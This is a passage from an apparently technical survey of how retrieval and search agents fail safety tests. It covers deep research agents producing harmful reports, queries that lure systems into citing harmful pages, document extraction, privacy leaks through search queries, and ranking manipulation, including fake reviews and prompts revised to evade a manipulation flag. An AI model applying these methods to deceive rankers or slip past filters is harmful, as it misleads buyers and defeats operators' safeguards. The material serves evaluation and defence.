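Because a correct answer can be harmless, three safety classifiers (LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) also classified each response, which counted as unsafe if at least two labeled it so. The resulting rates of harm were lower than the accuracies. Some correct answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the classifiers probably should have labeled these unsafe but didn't. In other correct answers, the model added that the information was for educational purposes only.

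The benchmark tests four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Models that use harmless documents well also answer more harmful questions correctly in the oracle condition | Not supported |
| Oracle documents cause the most harm, and on-topic documents cause more harm than none | The first part held for all five models, the second clearly only for Qwen and slightly for Phi |
| Refusals for lack of information are most common with random documents | Supported |
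| The safety classifiers often disagree | Supported |

For the first hypothesis, the correlation was actually negative, at −0.70. The abstract reports an inverse relationship, but with only five models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

On the last, Cohen's kappa between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, while the other two flagged about 15%. All three still showed broadly the same trends across the conditions.

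Every model behaved most safely with random documents, so a longer prompt alone does not seem to cause the problem. The on-topic results are harder to reconcile with those of An and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B was no less safe with on-topic documents than with none, whereas An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% when it was given safe documents.

The questions probably matter as well as the change of model. Many questions in RAG-Safety-Bench are about details from one particular article, which a small model may not remember. An and colleagues used more general questions, so a model that did not refuse could more easily draw on its own knowledge.

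This can happen in RAG-Safety-Bench too. In one example, Qwen refused to answer a question about chemical weapons when it had no documents. When given on-topic documents, it said that they lacked the answer but then supplied one. When given random documents, it said only that the answer was missing.

### Unwilling or unable

A system that does not answer a harmful question may be unwilling to answer or unable to find the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser illustrate the difference with a question about a violent method described in a particular text. Without documents, Phi-4 refused because the subject was dangerous, but with random documents it said it had no information, since the documents were about gardening and plant management.

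Both replies are safe, but the reply about gardening does not show that Phi-4 would refuse if the collection contained the text. A test that counts every refusal as a success therefore gives credit for bad retrieval. The system may start answering harmful questions once its operator improves the search or adds documents.

In tests by An and colleagues, retrieval hardly seemed to affect Gemma-7B's safety, largely because the model was bad at finding answers in documents. They then gave the 11 models 445 harmless questions, each with documents that contained the answer. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. The other ten answered between 64% and 78% correctly, and none refused more than 5%.

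Refusals in the oracle condition are a much clearer measure of unwillingness to answer. The five models in RAG-Safety-Bench answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when a document contained the answer, so few of their refusals in the oracle condition should come from an inability to use the document.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had a language model sort the responses by reason for refusal. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 85% of cases, so the two kinds of refusal are not always easy to tell apart. Many responses were neither harmful nor refusals. For example, Phi-4 answered a question about intercepting network traffic by explaining how to protect a network.

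### When the model writes the searches

In these tests, the model receives one set of documents, but a search agent can turn a harmful request into several searches of its own. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents*, which is unrelated to the SafeSearch benchmark of planted pages.

They compared a model without search, simple RAG that searches for the user's exact words, a search agent, and an agent with further training to answer ordinary questions correctly. A language model labelled each response to a harmful request as safe or unsafe and gave the safe ones a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. With S_i = 1 for a safe response and H_i for its helpfulness, the two measures are

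Harmful rate = (number of responses with S_i = 0) / N

Helpfulness given safety = Σ(H_i × S_i) / ΣS_i

The helpfulness measure separates an agent that offers a safe alternative from one that refuses everything. But each system's average covers only its own safe responses, so two systems' averages may come from different questions.

The search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same models without search, and up to three times as often after the extra training for accuracy. Harmful answers were also more common when the agent searched, especially when its queries were unsafe. This correlation does not show that searching caused the harm, because an agent already likely to comply probably searches more often.

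Zhan and colleagues then trained agents on ordinary and harmful questions together, rewarding each safe search query and penalizing each unsafe one. This cut the harmful rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by over 90% across three datasets. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of the agent trained only for accuracy.

### Harmful requests to deep research agents

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, gave 313 harmful requests to several models, first directly and then through WebThinker, an open-source research agent. They scored the responses in three ways. The keyword ASR counts a response as a success if it contains no words from a list of typical refusals. For the judge ASR, a language model decides whether the response is a refusal. DeepREJECT scores how far the response fulfils the request and provides useful knowledge. Each cell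 of the table gives the figure for the model alone, then the figure for the agent.

| Model | Keyword ASR | Judge ASR | DeepREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebThinker-32B | 19% / 52% | 1% / 63% | 0.01 / 2.28 |
| QwQ-32B | 7% / 49% | 0% / 42% | 0.01 / 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16% / 77% | 1% / 10% | 0.01 / 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% / 87% | 0% / 32% | 0.01 / 1.73 |

All three measures rose for all seven models tested this way, so the agent clearly made them less safe on these requests. The size of the effect is much less certain. For Qwen2.5-72B, the agent's ASR was 77% by one measure and 10% by another. The keyword test counts any report without the usual refusal phrases as a successful attack, even if the report is irrelevant, and it misses harmful reports that contain one of those phrases.

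Sometimes the measures move in opposite directions. When the researchers reworded the requests as academic questions, QwQ-32B's judge ASR in the agent rose from 42% to 95%, but its keyword ASR fell from 49% to 37%. They also tested an attack that alters the agent's research plan. This attack requires more access than an ordinary user has, so its results belong to a different threat model.

They added the agent's features to QwQ-32B one at a time to see which was responsible. The judge ASR was 16% with a research role in the prompt, 19% with web access as well, and 23% with long examples added. The full agent reached 42%, which suggests that splitting the work into steps has its own effect. The baseline for this experiment is unclear, because the paper reports a judge ASR for the model alone of 7% here and 0% in the main results.

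Without web search, the full agent had a similar judge ASR, but its DeepREJECT score fell from 2.31 to 1.71. Retrieval therefore seems mainly to make this agent's harmful reports more informative, while the role and the division into steps seem to make the model more likely to write them.

GPT-5.4, a more recent model, resisted much better, with a judge ASR of 0% alone and 10% in the agent. Its DeepREJECT score rose only from 1.69 to 1.99. The 1.69 is puzzling because, according to the judge, the model alone refused every request. It may have given detailed but safe replies that still scored points on DeepREJECT.

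Chen, Li and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the model's internal activations after each step and stops the research if it detects harm too often. It cut QwQ-32B's judge ASR from 42% to 5%. They warn that the monitor may also stop harmless research, and they leave tuning it to future work. Without a measured rate of false alarms, readers can't tell whether the monitor's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

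### Innocent-looking queries that lead to harmful pages

A system can also expose users to harmful material through its citations, even if its own text is harmless. *When Search Goes Wrong* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) introduces CREST-Search, which is designed to find queries that have this effect and needs only black-box access to the system.

In CREST-Search, one language model writes a query that should look harmless, using sensitive keywords, exaggeration or an assigned role. CREST-Search sends the query to the target system and runs the cited pages through automatic content filters. If the filters flag none of the pages, another model suggests how to revise the query, for up to ten rounds. Ou and colleagues used the successful queries to train a model that writes effective ones more quickly.

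CREST-Search was tested on four search-enabled models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2 generations. The test used 1,500 queries, 100 for each combination of three strategies and five kinds of harm (harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence). CREST-Search detected a risk for 80.5% of the queries, compared with 11.6% for the best of four older methods. In 74.7% of the detected cases, a cited page was harmful but the answer was not, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed them.

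The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were designed to make a model write harmful text, not cite harmful pages. The training queries came from attacks on one of the four targets, GPT-4o-search-preview, so only the results for the other three show whether the queries transfer to a new system.

CREST-Search looks for queries that cause harmful citations, so the 80.5% also doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see such citations. More searching finds more of these queries. In one experiment, raising the limit from one round of revision to ten increased the detection rate for harassment from 34.6% to 73.8%.

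Ou and colleagues count a risk if either of two filters flags the response or a cited page, which probably adds false positives. A filter for violence or self-harm, for example, might flag a news report or a page that offers help. The paper describes the danger as citing "harmful or low-credibility" pages, but its filters check only for harmful content and not for reliability, so a page of false but polite medical advice could pass.

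### Extracting documents and testing for membership

Attacks on confidentiality try to extract information that a system stores, rather than make it write something harmful. Xu and colleagues put 16 of their 64 attack papers in this group. Some attacks recover a record chosen in advance, such as the garden centre's wholesale price for grass seed, while others try to recover as much of an unknown collection as possible.

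If the attack targets a chosen record, a tester can check whether the answers reveal it. The score for an attack on a whole collection should be the share of the protected content that the attacker recovers within a fixed number of queries. A per-query success rate would not distinguish an attack that keeps extracting the same paragraph from one that finds a new paragraph each time.

The queries may look ordinary. Xu and colleagues describe one attack, IKEA, that extracts content without an explicit jailbreak, and another, RAGCRAWLER, that adapts its questions to follow relations between items in the collection. A filter that checks each query separately could approve all of them, so the defence also has to account for what a user has already learned.

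Defence and evaluation papers study such open-ended attacks much less often than attack papers do. In the survey, 31 of 64 attack papers have an open-ended target, either extracting unknown content or affecting unknown future queries. Only two of 56 defence papers and one of 15 evaluation papers focus on such targets.

An attacker uses membership inference to find out whether a document is in the collection. That fact alone can be sensitive, for example if the collection consists of customer complaints. The attacks Xu and colleagues list include S²MIA, which compares the candidate document with the text the system generates, and IA, in which the attacker asks questions that the system can answer only if it has the document.

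A tester needs documents that are in the collection and similar ones that are not, and the ratio between them affects how useful the attack looks. Suppose an attack recognises 60% of the documents in the collection and wrongly reports 5% of the others as being in it. If half the candidates are in the collection, 92% of its positive results are correct. If one in 100 is, only 11% are correct. An attack can therefore look strong in a balanced test but be of little use when few of the candidates are in the collection.

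The language model may also know a public document from its training. A clean run with the candidate removed from the collection would show whether the answers depend on that document.

### What an agent's searches reveal

An agent that combines private files with web search can leak information through its search queries, even if it tells the user nothing improper. Search providers, for example, see every query it sends them. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures what such an observer could work out from the queries alone.

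In one example from Gurung and colleagues, an agent at a company called Lee's Market searches twice for the growth of the company's online traffic in 2020. It then finds the figure, 15%, in a private document. It needs this figure for the next question, so its third search contains "15%" even though it is about something else. None of the queries states the company's growth, but an observer who sees all three could guess it. Gurung and colleagues call this the mosaic effect.

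The benchmark has 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which an answer becomes part of a later question. Of these, 790 need both private and web documents, 207 need only private ones, and four need only the web. The private documents belong to three fictional companies, and the web pages come from a fixed collection. Gurung and colleagues generated 2,784 candidate chains and removed nearly two-thirds of them through automated and human checks.

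A second language model plays the observer. It sees the agent's web queries in order, but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. Gurung and colleagues measure three levels of leakage:

- *Intent leakage*: the observer can tell which questions the agent is researching.
- *Answer leakage*: the observer can answer questions about the private documents when given those questions.
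- *Full-information leakage*: the observer can state true private facts without any such help.

The main figure, privacy leakage, is the share of tasks in which at least one of the observer's answers or claims fully or partly matches a private fact. It excludes intent leakage. Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that answer leakage slightly overstates the danger, because the questions point the observer to connections it might otherwise have missed.

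They tested six open models and found frequent leakage at all three levels. A prompt warning the agent about leaks helped Gemma4-31B-IT a lot but barely helped StepFun-3.5-Flash. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it lowered privacy leakage from 34.0% to 25.5%, apparently because the agent made fewer web searches rather than wording them more carefully.

Training had a larger effect. Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct once for accuracy alone and once with an added penalty for leaks, a method they call PA-DR. The penalty uses a classifier that estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks private information. For a new batch of queries w and the recent batches W, which include w, the costs are

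Direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

Mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose the new batch has a leak probability of 0.3 and the earlier ones 0.4, but together they reach 0.9. The direct cost is zero and the mosaic cost is 0.4, so the agent is penalised 0.4 for a batch that looks harmless by itself.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Whole chain correct | Privacy leakage |
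|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for accuracy | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| PA-DR | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| PA-DR with privacy prompt | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| PA-DR with all names removed from web queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training for accuracy made leakage worse, partly because the agent sent more web queries, 7.4 per chain instead of 3.8. The PA-DR agent also sent more queries than the original, 5.1 per chain, but revealed less in each. It named the company in 16.8% of its queries, and 5.3% of its queries included a percentage, compared with 42.9% and 17.3% for the original.

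The leakage rates depend heavily on the observer and judge. StepFun-3.5-Flash filled both roles in the main evaluation and also supplied the labels for training the leak classifier, so PA-DR may have learned to avoid the leaks that this model detects. Gurung and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 100 of the test chains with Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger observer. Privacy leakage rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the original agent and roughly doubled for PA-DR, from 7.3% to 14.3%. PA-DR's improvement over the original agent was still large.

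These rates also apply to an observer who sees every query for one task, in order and unmixed with other traffic. A provider that handles only some of the searches, or cannot tell which belong together, would probably learn less, but Gurung and colleagues did not test this. They also treat every private fact as equally sensitive, so a leaked count of job applications weighs as much as a leaked training budget.

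## Benchmarks for manipulated product and source rankings

To test ranking manipulation, a researcher takes a query and a fixed list of items, often ten, and records how an LLM ranker orders them. The researcher then edits only one item's description, as a seller or publisher would, and runs the ranker again. The result is how many places the edited item gains or loses.

The benchmarks below all fix the list of candidates in advance, so they don't show whether a retriever would still find the item after the edit.

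### Where optimization becomes manipulation

A benchmark needs a rule for what counts as an attack, because sellers can also improve their rankings legitimately, for example by writing clearer descriptions. Researchers usually borrow the terms "white-hat" and "black-hat" from search engine optimization (SEO). *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) uses "white-hat" for benign improvements that convince the model of a document's relevance, and "black-hat" for adversarial methods such as prompt injection. It also calls white-hat methods ethical because site owners change only their own documents, but a seller can also put an injection into their own product description, so ownership doesn't separate the two groups.

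Nimase and colleagues instead sort methods by the attacker's access to the ranker. In GEO-BENCH's white-hat methods, a language model without access to the ranker rewrites descriptions in a fixed style. One style adds statistics and another adds quotations. If the original description contains none, the model has to supply them from memory or make them up.

*E-GEO*, a product-ranking benchmark by Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), counts fabricated statistics, fake awards and invented testimonials as attacks and requires legitimate rewrites to stay factual. Its lists of legitimate styles and attacks still nearly overlap. The legitimate styles include using technical terminology and formatting the text like a language model's output. The attacks include flooding the text with jargon and imitating the style that models prefer.

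Truthfulness is probably the rule that matters most to buyers, but checking it is hard to automate, because a ranker can't verify a claim about a fork's durability from the seller's description. A description can also be entirely true and still be full of words meant only for the ranker.

### Visibility in answers and competing sellers

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) coined the term "generative engine optimization" and introduced GEO-bench, a set of about 1,000 information-seeking queries, each paired with five websites. They rewrote pages in various styles and measured visibility mainly by word count, meaning the share of the answer's words that discuss the edited page. Puerto and colleagues describe the results as giving some early grounds for optimism that rewriting works.

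Word count is a poor measure for product recommendations, because a long explanation of why a product is unsuitable would improve its score. Puerto and colleagues therefore measure how early the model cites a document. They also argue that the 2024 results agree with theirs, because the scores generally fall when adjusted for citation position. That argument holds only if the scores fall below those of the unedited pages on the same measure.

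C-SEO Bench has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains, three for product recommendation and three for question answering. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents in several styles, most of which come from Aggarwal and colleagues. Puerto and colleagues added Content Improvement, which combines the other styles, and LLM Guidance, which puts a summary for language models at the start of the document.

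The table shows the average number of places gained when one document changes and GPT-4o-mini also writes the answer. In the last row, the researchers keep the text the same but move the document to the top of the model's input.

| Change | Retail | Video games | Books | Web | News | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guidance | +0.36 | +0.24 | +0.14 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Content Improvement | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.11 |
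| Adding statistics | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Moving the document to the top | +2.77 | +1.89 | +1.60 | +0.87 | +0.70 | +1.54 |

Only three of the gains from rewriting were statistically significant: LLM Guidance for retail and video games, and Content Improvement for retail. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the answering model, no gain was significant, and every rewriting style lowered the average rank in retail.

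Some products moved more than these averages. LLM Guidance left 61% of retail products in place, raised 26% and lowered 13%. A style with no significant result may also still produce a very small gain, which the test could easily miss because the margin of error with 500 retail queries is about a tenth of a place.

Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO is much more effective than rewriting for the language model, but their experiment only shows how much a top position in the search results helps, not how hard it is for a site owner to get one. The benefit also shrinks quickly at lower positions. In retail, it was 2.77 places for the first position and 0.67 for the third, and documents in the fifth position or lower lost places on average.

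C-SEO Bench also tests what happens when competitors use the same method. If Δ(α) is the average number of places gained by adopters when a share α of the documents has adopted it, the overall score is the area under the curve:

AUC = ∫₀¹ Δ(α) dα

This score is useful to a seller who does not know how many competitors are rewriting their pages. LLM Guidance did better on it than Content Improvement in both domains tested, retail and video games. For both methods, the gain per rewritten document fell steadily towards zero as the number of rewritten documents grew.

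The end point follows largely from arithmetic, because ranks in a fixed list always add up to the same total, so sellers can't all move up at once. The experiment also shows that early adopters benefit and that their advantage wears off gradually. Puerto and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on black-hat attacks, where competition led to a prisoner's dilemma in which each seller has a reason to attack, although all would be better off if nobody did.

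### Fifteen methods on the same lists

Despite its name, GEO-BENCH is unrelated to the 2024 query set. Nimase and colleagues built it to compare attacks and ordinary rewriting under the same conditions. Its 15 methods fall into three threat models:

- *White-box*: STS, RAF and StealthRank use the ranker's weights to find a suffix, a short string added to the end of the description. STS looks only for a higher rank. RAF also tries to keep the text readable, and StealthRank tries to keep it fluent and free of promotional words.
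- *Black-box*: Zero-Shot asks a language model once for a persuasive suffix. TAP, a tree search, has the model propose several suffixes, scores them with the ranker, and develops the best ones further for up to five levels.
- *White-hat*: ten styles from C-SEO Bench rewrite the whole description.

Each of the 729 items in the 83 lists serves as a target, in the ten shuffled orders described earlier. Every query is "I am looking for a" followed by a type of item. The score is the normalized rank gain, where moving up one place in a list of ten is worth 0.11.

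The table gives the average gain on four 2024 LLM rankers and on a cross-encoder, a reranker that scores each item against the query separately. The white-box methods used the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the main ranker. TAP also ran its search on that ranker.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o-mini | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.009 | −0.002 | 0.015 |
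| RAF | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.135 |
| TAP | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.129 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.071 | −0.103 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.048 | −0.029 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.051 |
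| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 0.146 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.288 |

On the main ranker, TAP gained 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten. It moved 24% of the targets into first place, compared with 22% for Content Improvement. TAP's lead over Content Improvement was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons between methods. The white-box suffixes gained between 0.013 and 0.031 and moved at most 10% of the targets into first place.

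The order of the methods was similar on all four LLM rankers, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, but the size of the gains varied. Content Improvement gained more than three times as much on Mistral 7B as on GPT-4o-mini. Results from one ranker are therefore more useful for identifying the strongest method than for estimating its gains on other rankers.

Adding quotations raised the target's rank on every LLM ranker but lowered it on the cross-encoder, where LLM Guidance helped most. Nimase and colleagues suggest that LLM Guidance worked well there because its summary repeats the product type and so matches the query more closely. They do not treat the cross-encoder as a measure of true relevance, and they leave the study of what human readers think of the edits to future work.

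The results for rewriting look better in GEO-BENCH than in C-SEO Bench. GPT-4o-mini wrote the edits in both benchmarks. When it was also the ranker, Content Improvement gained about 0.7 places in GEO-BENCH and at most 0.18 in C-SEO Bench. The queries may explain part of the difference. A request for "a video game" gives little basis for ranking one item above another, so style may matter more than it does for a specific request. Neither study isolates the effect of the query.

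Averages across GEO-BENCH's five datasets can also mislead, because gains vary widely between datasets. TAP gained 0.32 on one product dataset and 0.05 on another. RAF gained 0.18 on the first but had negative gains on two others. Weighting targets equally, instead of datasets, raises RAF's average from 0.026 to 0.097, above Zero-Shot but still below TAP and most of the effective rewriting styles. STS produced valid suffixes on only one dataset, where no method gained more than 0.063. Its 0.013 should therefore be compared with TAP's 0.05 on that dataset, not with TAP's average of 0.179.

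### Why access to the weights did not help

An attacker with a ranker's weights can calculate how each change to a suffix affects the chance that the target comes first. But the result depends on the ranker's whole prompt, including the platform's instructions, the wording of the query and the format of the list. In the main experiment, the white-box attackers had the weights but did not know this prompt, so each method optimized its suffix inside its own prompt. RAF even optimized for a reply that begins in a particular data format.

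When the platform's prompt replaces the attacker's, a suffix calculated for the exact text around it may have little effect. A persuasive product description still makes sense in a different prompt, and Nimase and colleagues suggest that this is why rewriting transferred better.

Unfamiliar product orders can't account for the gap, because all three white-box methods shuffled the products while optimizing. Computing time doesn't explain it either, because TAP used less, about 300 GPU hours in total, compared with about 400 for RAF and 430 for StealthRank. Nor did TAP have a stronger model to write its suffixes, since by default the attacker was the same Llama model as the ranker.

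TAP seems to have been effective because it used feedback. Zero-Shot used the same model to write suffixes but got no scores from the ranker, and gained only 0.053. TAP scored an average of 37 candidate suffixes per target, each in two random orders. It submitted them to the deployed system, so it could identify suffixes that worked under the platform's prompt without access to that prompt.

TAP also had an advantage over the white-box methods because the test scored it under the same prompt it had used in its search. The experiment shows that having the weights helps little without the prompt, but it doesn't establish that attacks using weights are weak in general. Nimase and colleagues say that the direct test would be to optimize a suffix on the deployed prompt, and that optimizing over many prompts might also close the gap.

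### What filters catch

GEO-BENCH measures detectability with a keyword filter, a perplexity filter and an LLM judge. The keyword filter looks for 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". The judge, Qwen2.5 14B, decides whether any part of a description seems to be written for the ranker and not for shoppers.

The keyword filter flags 6% of the unedited descriptions, so Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to give the same false-positive rate. They also combined the two filters at a false-positive rate of 10%. To measure the gain that remains after filtering, they replaced each flagged edit with the original text, which has a gain of zero.

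| Method | Flagged by keywords | Flagged by judge | Gain without filter | Gain after keywords | Gain after judge | Gain after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank | 54% | 100% | 0.031 | −0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| RAF | 21% | 55% | 0.026 | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| TAP, Llama attacker | 44% | 60% | 0.179 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen attacker | 43% | 22% | 0.177 | 0.095 | 0.136 | 0.081 |
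| Content Improvement | 74% | 31% | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 40% | 76% | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 19% | 74% | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative | 31% | 10% | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| LLM Guidance | 39% | 18% | 0.079 | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.046 |

A perplexity filter is useful only against the white-box suffixes, which raised the perplexity of descriptions to between 1.6 and 9 times that of the originals. TAP and the stronger rewriting styles lowered perplexity, so the filter would let them through.

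The keyword filter and the judge mostly catch different edits. The filter removes nearly all the gain from Content Improvement, which tends to produce advertising copy, but little of the gain from added statistics. The judge does the opposite. Within a style, the judge also tends to flag edits that were ineffective anyway. Most of the Content Improvement edits it caught had not raised the product's rank, so the style kept 86% of its gain.

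With both filters, no rewriting style gains more than 0.046. TAP with the Qwen attacker still gains 0.081, the most of any method, partly because the judge misses so many of its suffixes. The judge is the same model as this attacker, so it may be less likely to flag text that it could have written itself, though the experiment can't separate this effect from other differences between the two attackers.

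How well both filters work also depends on the type of text. The keyword filter flagged none of the unedited descriptions in two of the product datasets, but it flagged 20% of the texts from C-SEO Bench, where news and debate articles often contain the listed words. With its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on four datasets, the judge flagged 43% of the unedited descriptions in the fifth, though that dataset has only 30 items.

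None of the attacks was designed to deceive the judge. TAP's attacker was told to avoid promotional words, but 44% of its suffixes contained at least one. Detection rates could be lower against an attacker that gets feedback from the filters as well as the ranker.

### Newer rankers and suspicious products

*E-GEO* tests newer models on longer and more specific requests. Bagga and colleagues took 13,746 product requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods, had language models rewrite them as questions to a shopping assistant, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. The requests average about 59 words and often mention a budget or problems with an earlier purchase. In one audit, three annotators judged an average of 8.9 of the ten listings relevant.

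For each of 2,000 test queries, a language model rewrites one randomly chosen listing without seeing the query. In the simplest version of the test, its only instruction is one sentence asking it to optimize the description so that an LLM will rank it higher. The table shows the average number of places gained for four of the seven rewriters. Most of the standard errors are about 0.07.

| Rewriter | GPT-5 as ranker | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
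|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.41 | +0.65 | +0.13 | +0.87 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.20 | +0.72 | +0.45 | +0.77 | +1.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.05 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.40 | −0.49 | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o-mini was the worst of the seven rewriters and lowered the average rank with every ranker. It was also the default rewriter in C-SEO Bench and GEO-BENCH, so both benchmarks may understate what a stronger rewriter can achieve.

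Bagga and colleagues next tried 15 styles with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, and only four matched or beat the one-sentence instruction. They then used another language model to revise each prompt repeatedly, based on how well the rewritten listings ranked. This improved results for 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranker. The revised prompts became more alike, with instructions to write factual, keyword-rich text that is easy to scan and matches likely buyer requests.

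Much of this improvement came from repairing bad prompts. A prompt for writing a short story, deliberately included as a bad one, went from losing more than four places to losing at most about half a place. On GPT-5, which the revision process had never used, only four of the 15 revised prompts improved rankings on average, and the best gained 0.11 places. None of the revised prompts for GPT-4.1 did as well on average as the one-sentence instruction given to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a seller, the choice of rewriter seems to matter more than the wording of the prompt.

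The ranker prompt in *E-GEO* also includes a simple defence, an instruction to lower the rank of manipulative descriptions and list any products that look questionable. Bagga and colleagues tested 14 attacks against it, with 200 queries for each attack and ranker. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of the attacks, while the other three rankers flagged fewer. Products tended to rank lower under the attacks that the rankers flagged more often. This shows that the rankers follow the instruction, but it doesn't show whether they would resist manipulation without it.

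In a second experiment, a language model revised four prompts to raise the product's rank without being flagged. Three of the four started as attacks. Averaged over the four prompts and five rankers, the share of flagged listings fell by 60 percentage points and the rank improved by 2.2 places. The prompt that began by asking for extreme superlatives was flagged every time at first and less than 8% of the time at the end. With GPT-5 as the ranker, that prompt lowered the product by 4.14 places at first and raised it by 0.52 at the end.

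Bagga and colleagues conclude that, under this defence, higher ranks come from better content rather than manipulation. The revised prompts support this conclusion, since they ask for a neutral tone and warn against exaggeration. But a successful covert attack would also produce higher ranks and fewer flags, so distinguishing it from better content requires checking the rewritten claims. Three volunteers did this for 100 listings and rated their faithfulness to the original at 91 out of 100 on average, but those listings came from one of the ordinary revised prompts, not from the attack experiment.

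### Moving the last product to the top

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its method, CORE, adds text to the last product in a list of ten to move it to the top. The paper tests CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 using ProductBench, which has 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories. The most effective type of added text moved the product into the top five in 91.4% of cases and into first place in 80.3%. Without added text, the product never reached the top five.

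CORE can add three types of text: a string optimized on a smaller model that imitates the ranker, an argument for choosing the product, or a supposed customer review. A language model drafts the argument or review, CORE submits the edited list to the ranker, and the model revises the draft until the resulting order is close enough to the desired one. For beauty products on GPT-4o, the optimized string put 37% of the target products first, compared with 82% for the argument and 85% for the review.

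Jin and colleagues present CORE partly as a way to make small businesses and independent creators more visible. Yet its reviews describe purchases and product use that never happened. *E-GEO* classifies invented testimonials like these as an attack. A perplexity filter would probably miss the reviews, since they are almost as predictable as ordinary text. CORE's optimized strings are easy to catch because their perplexity is 1,000 to 2,000, compared with about 30 for normal descriptions.

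The 80% is not directly comparable with the 24% of targets that TAP moved into first place in GEO-BENCH. CORE's targets all start in last place, and Jin and colleagues found that the models largely keep the order in which they receive the products. GEO-BENCH uses every item as a target and shuffles the order.

CORE also fits its text to one query and one list of competitors, using feedback from the same model it is tested on. This can make a method look stronger than it would be for other customers. When TAP's search ended, 61% of the targets ranked first in the two random orders used for feedback. In the ten orders used for the test, only 32% had a median rank of first, though part of the gap arises because the 32% figure weights each dataset equally.

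Jin and colleagues report that CORE's arguments and reviews outperformed STS, TAP, StealthRank and RAF. But they prepared the texts for those four methods with Llama 3.1 8B and transferred them to the larger models, while CORE could revise its arguments and reviews using feedback from each target model. Since feedback also made the difference between TAP and Zero-Shot in GEO-BENCH, CORE's lead may come as much from this feedback as from the type of text it adds.

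## Tests of recommender systems built on language models

A recommender uses what it knows about a person as well as a list of items, so two customers of the garden centre may see different products. Yang, Yu and colleagues, in *Get the Agents Drunk* (2025), write the model's input as

X = P ⊕ m_u ⊕ M ⊕ C

Here P is the platform's prompt template, m_u describes the user, M describes the items the user has already bought or rated, and C describes the candidates. The rankers in the previous benchmarks had no m_u or M.

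The model itself may also differ. Some developers fine-tune it on records of who bought what, so past behaviour shapes its weights as well as its input. Others build agents that keep a written memory of each user or item and revise it after every interaction. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), who survey more than 200 studies in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe attacks on each of these parts:

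- *Fake interactions*: the attacker registers accounts that rate the target item highly and otherwise behave like ordinary customers. The ratings take effect when the platform retrains its model. Researchers call this a shilling attack.
- *Edited item text*: a seller changes a title or description, which can work as soon as the recommender reads it.
- *Backdoors*: the attacker puts a trigger into item text that the platform uses for training. The model then recommends items containing the trigger, whatever the user likes.
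- *Tampered memory*: text in an item's description interferes with what an agent writes to its memory.

### RecAD and other libraries for conventional recommenders

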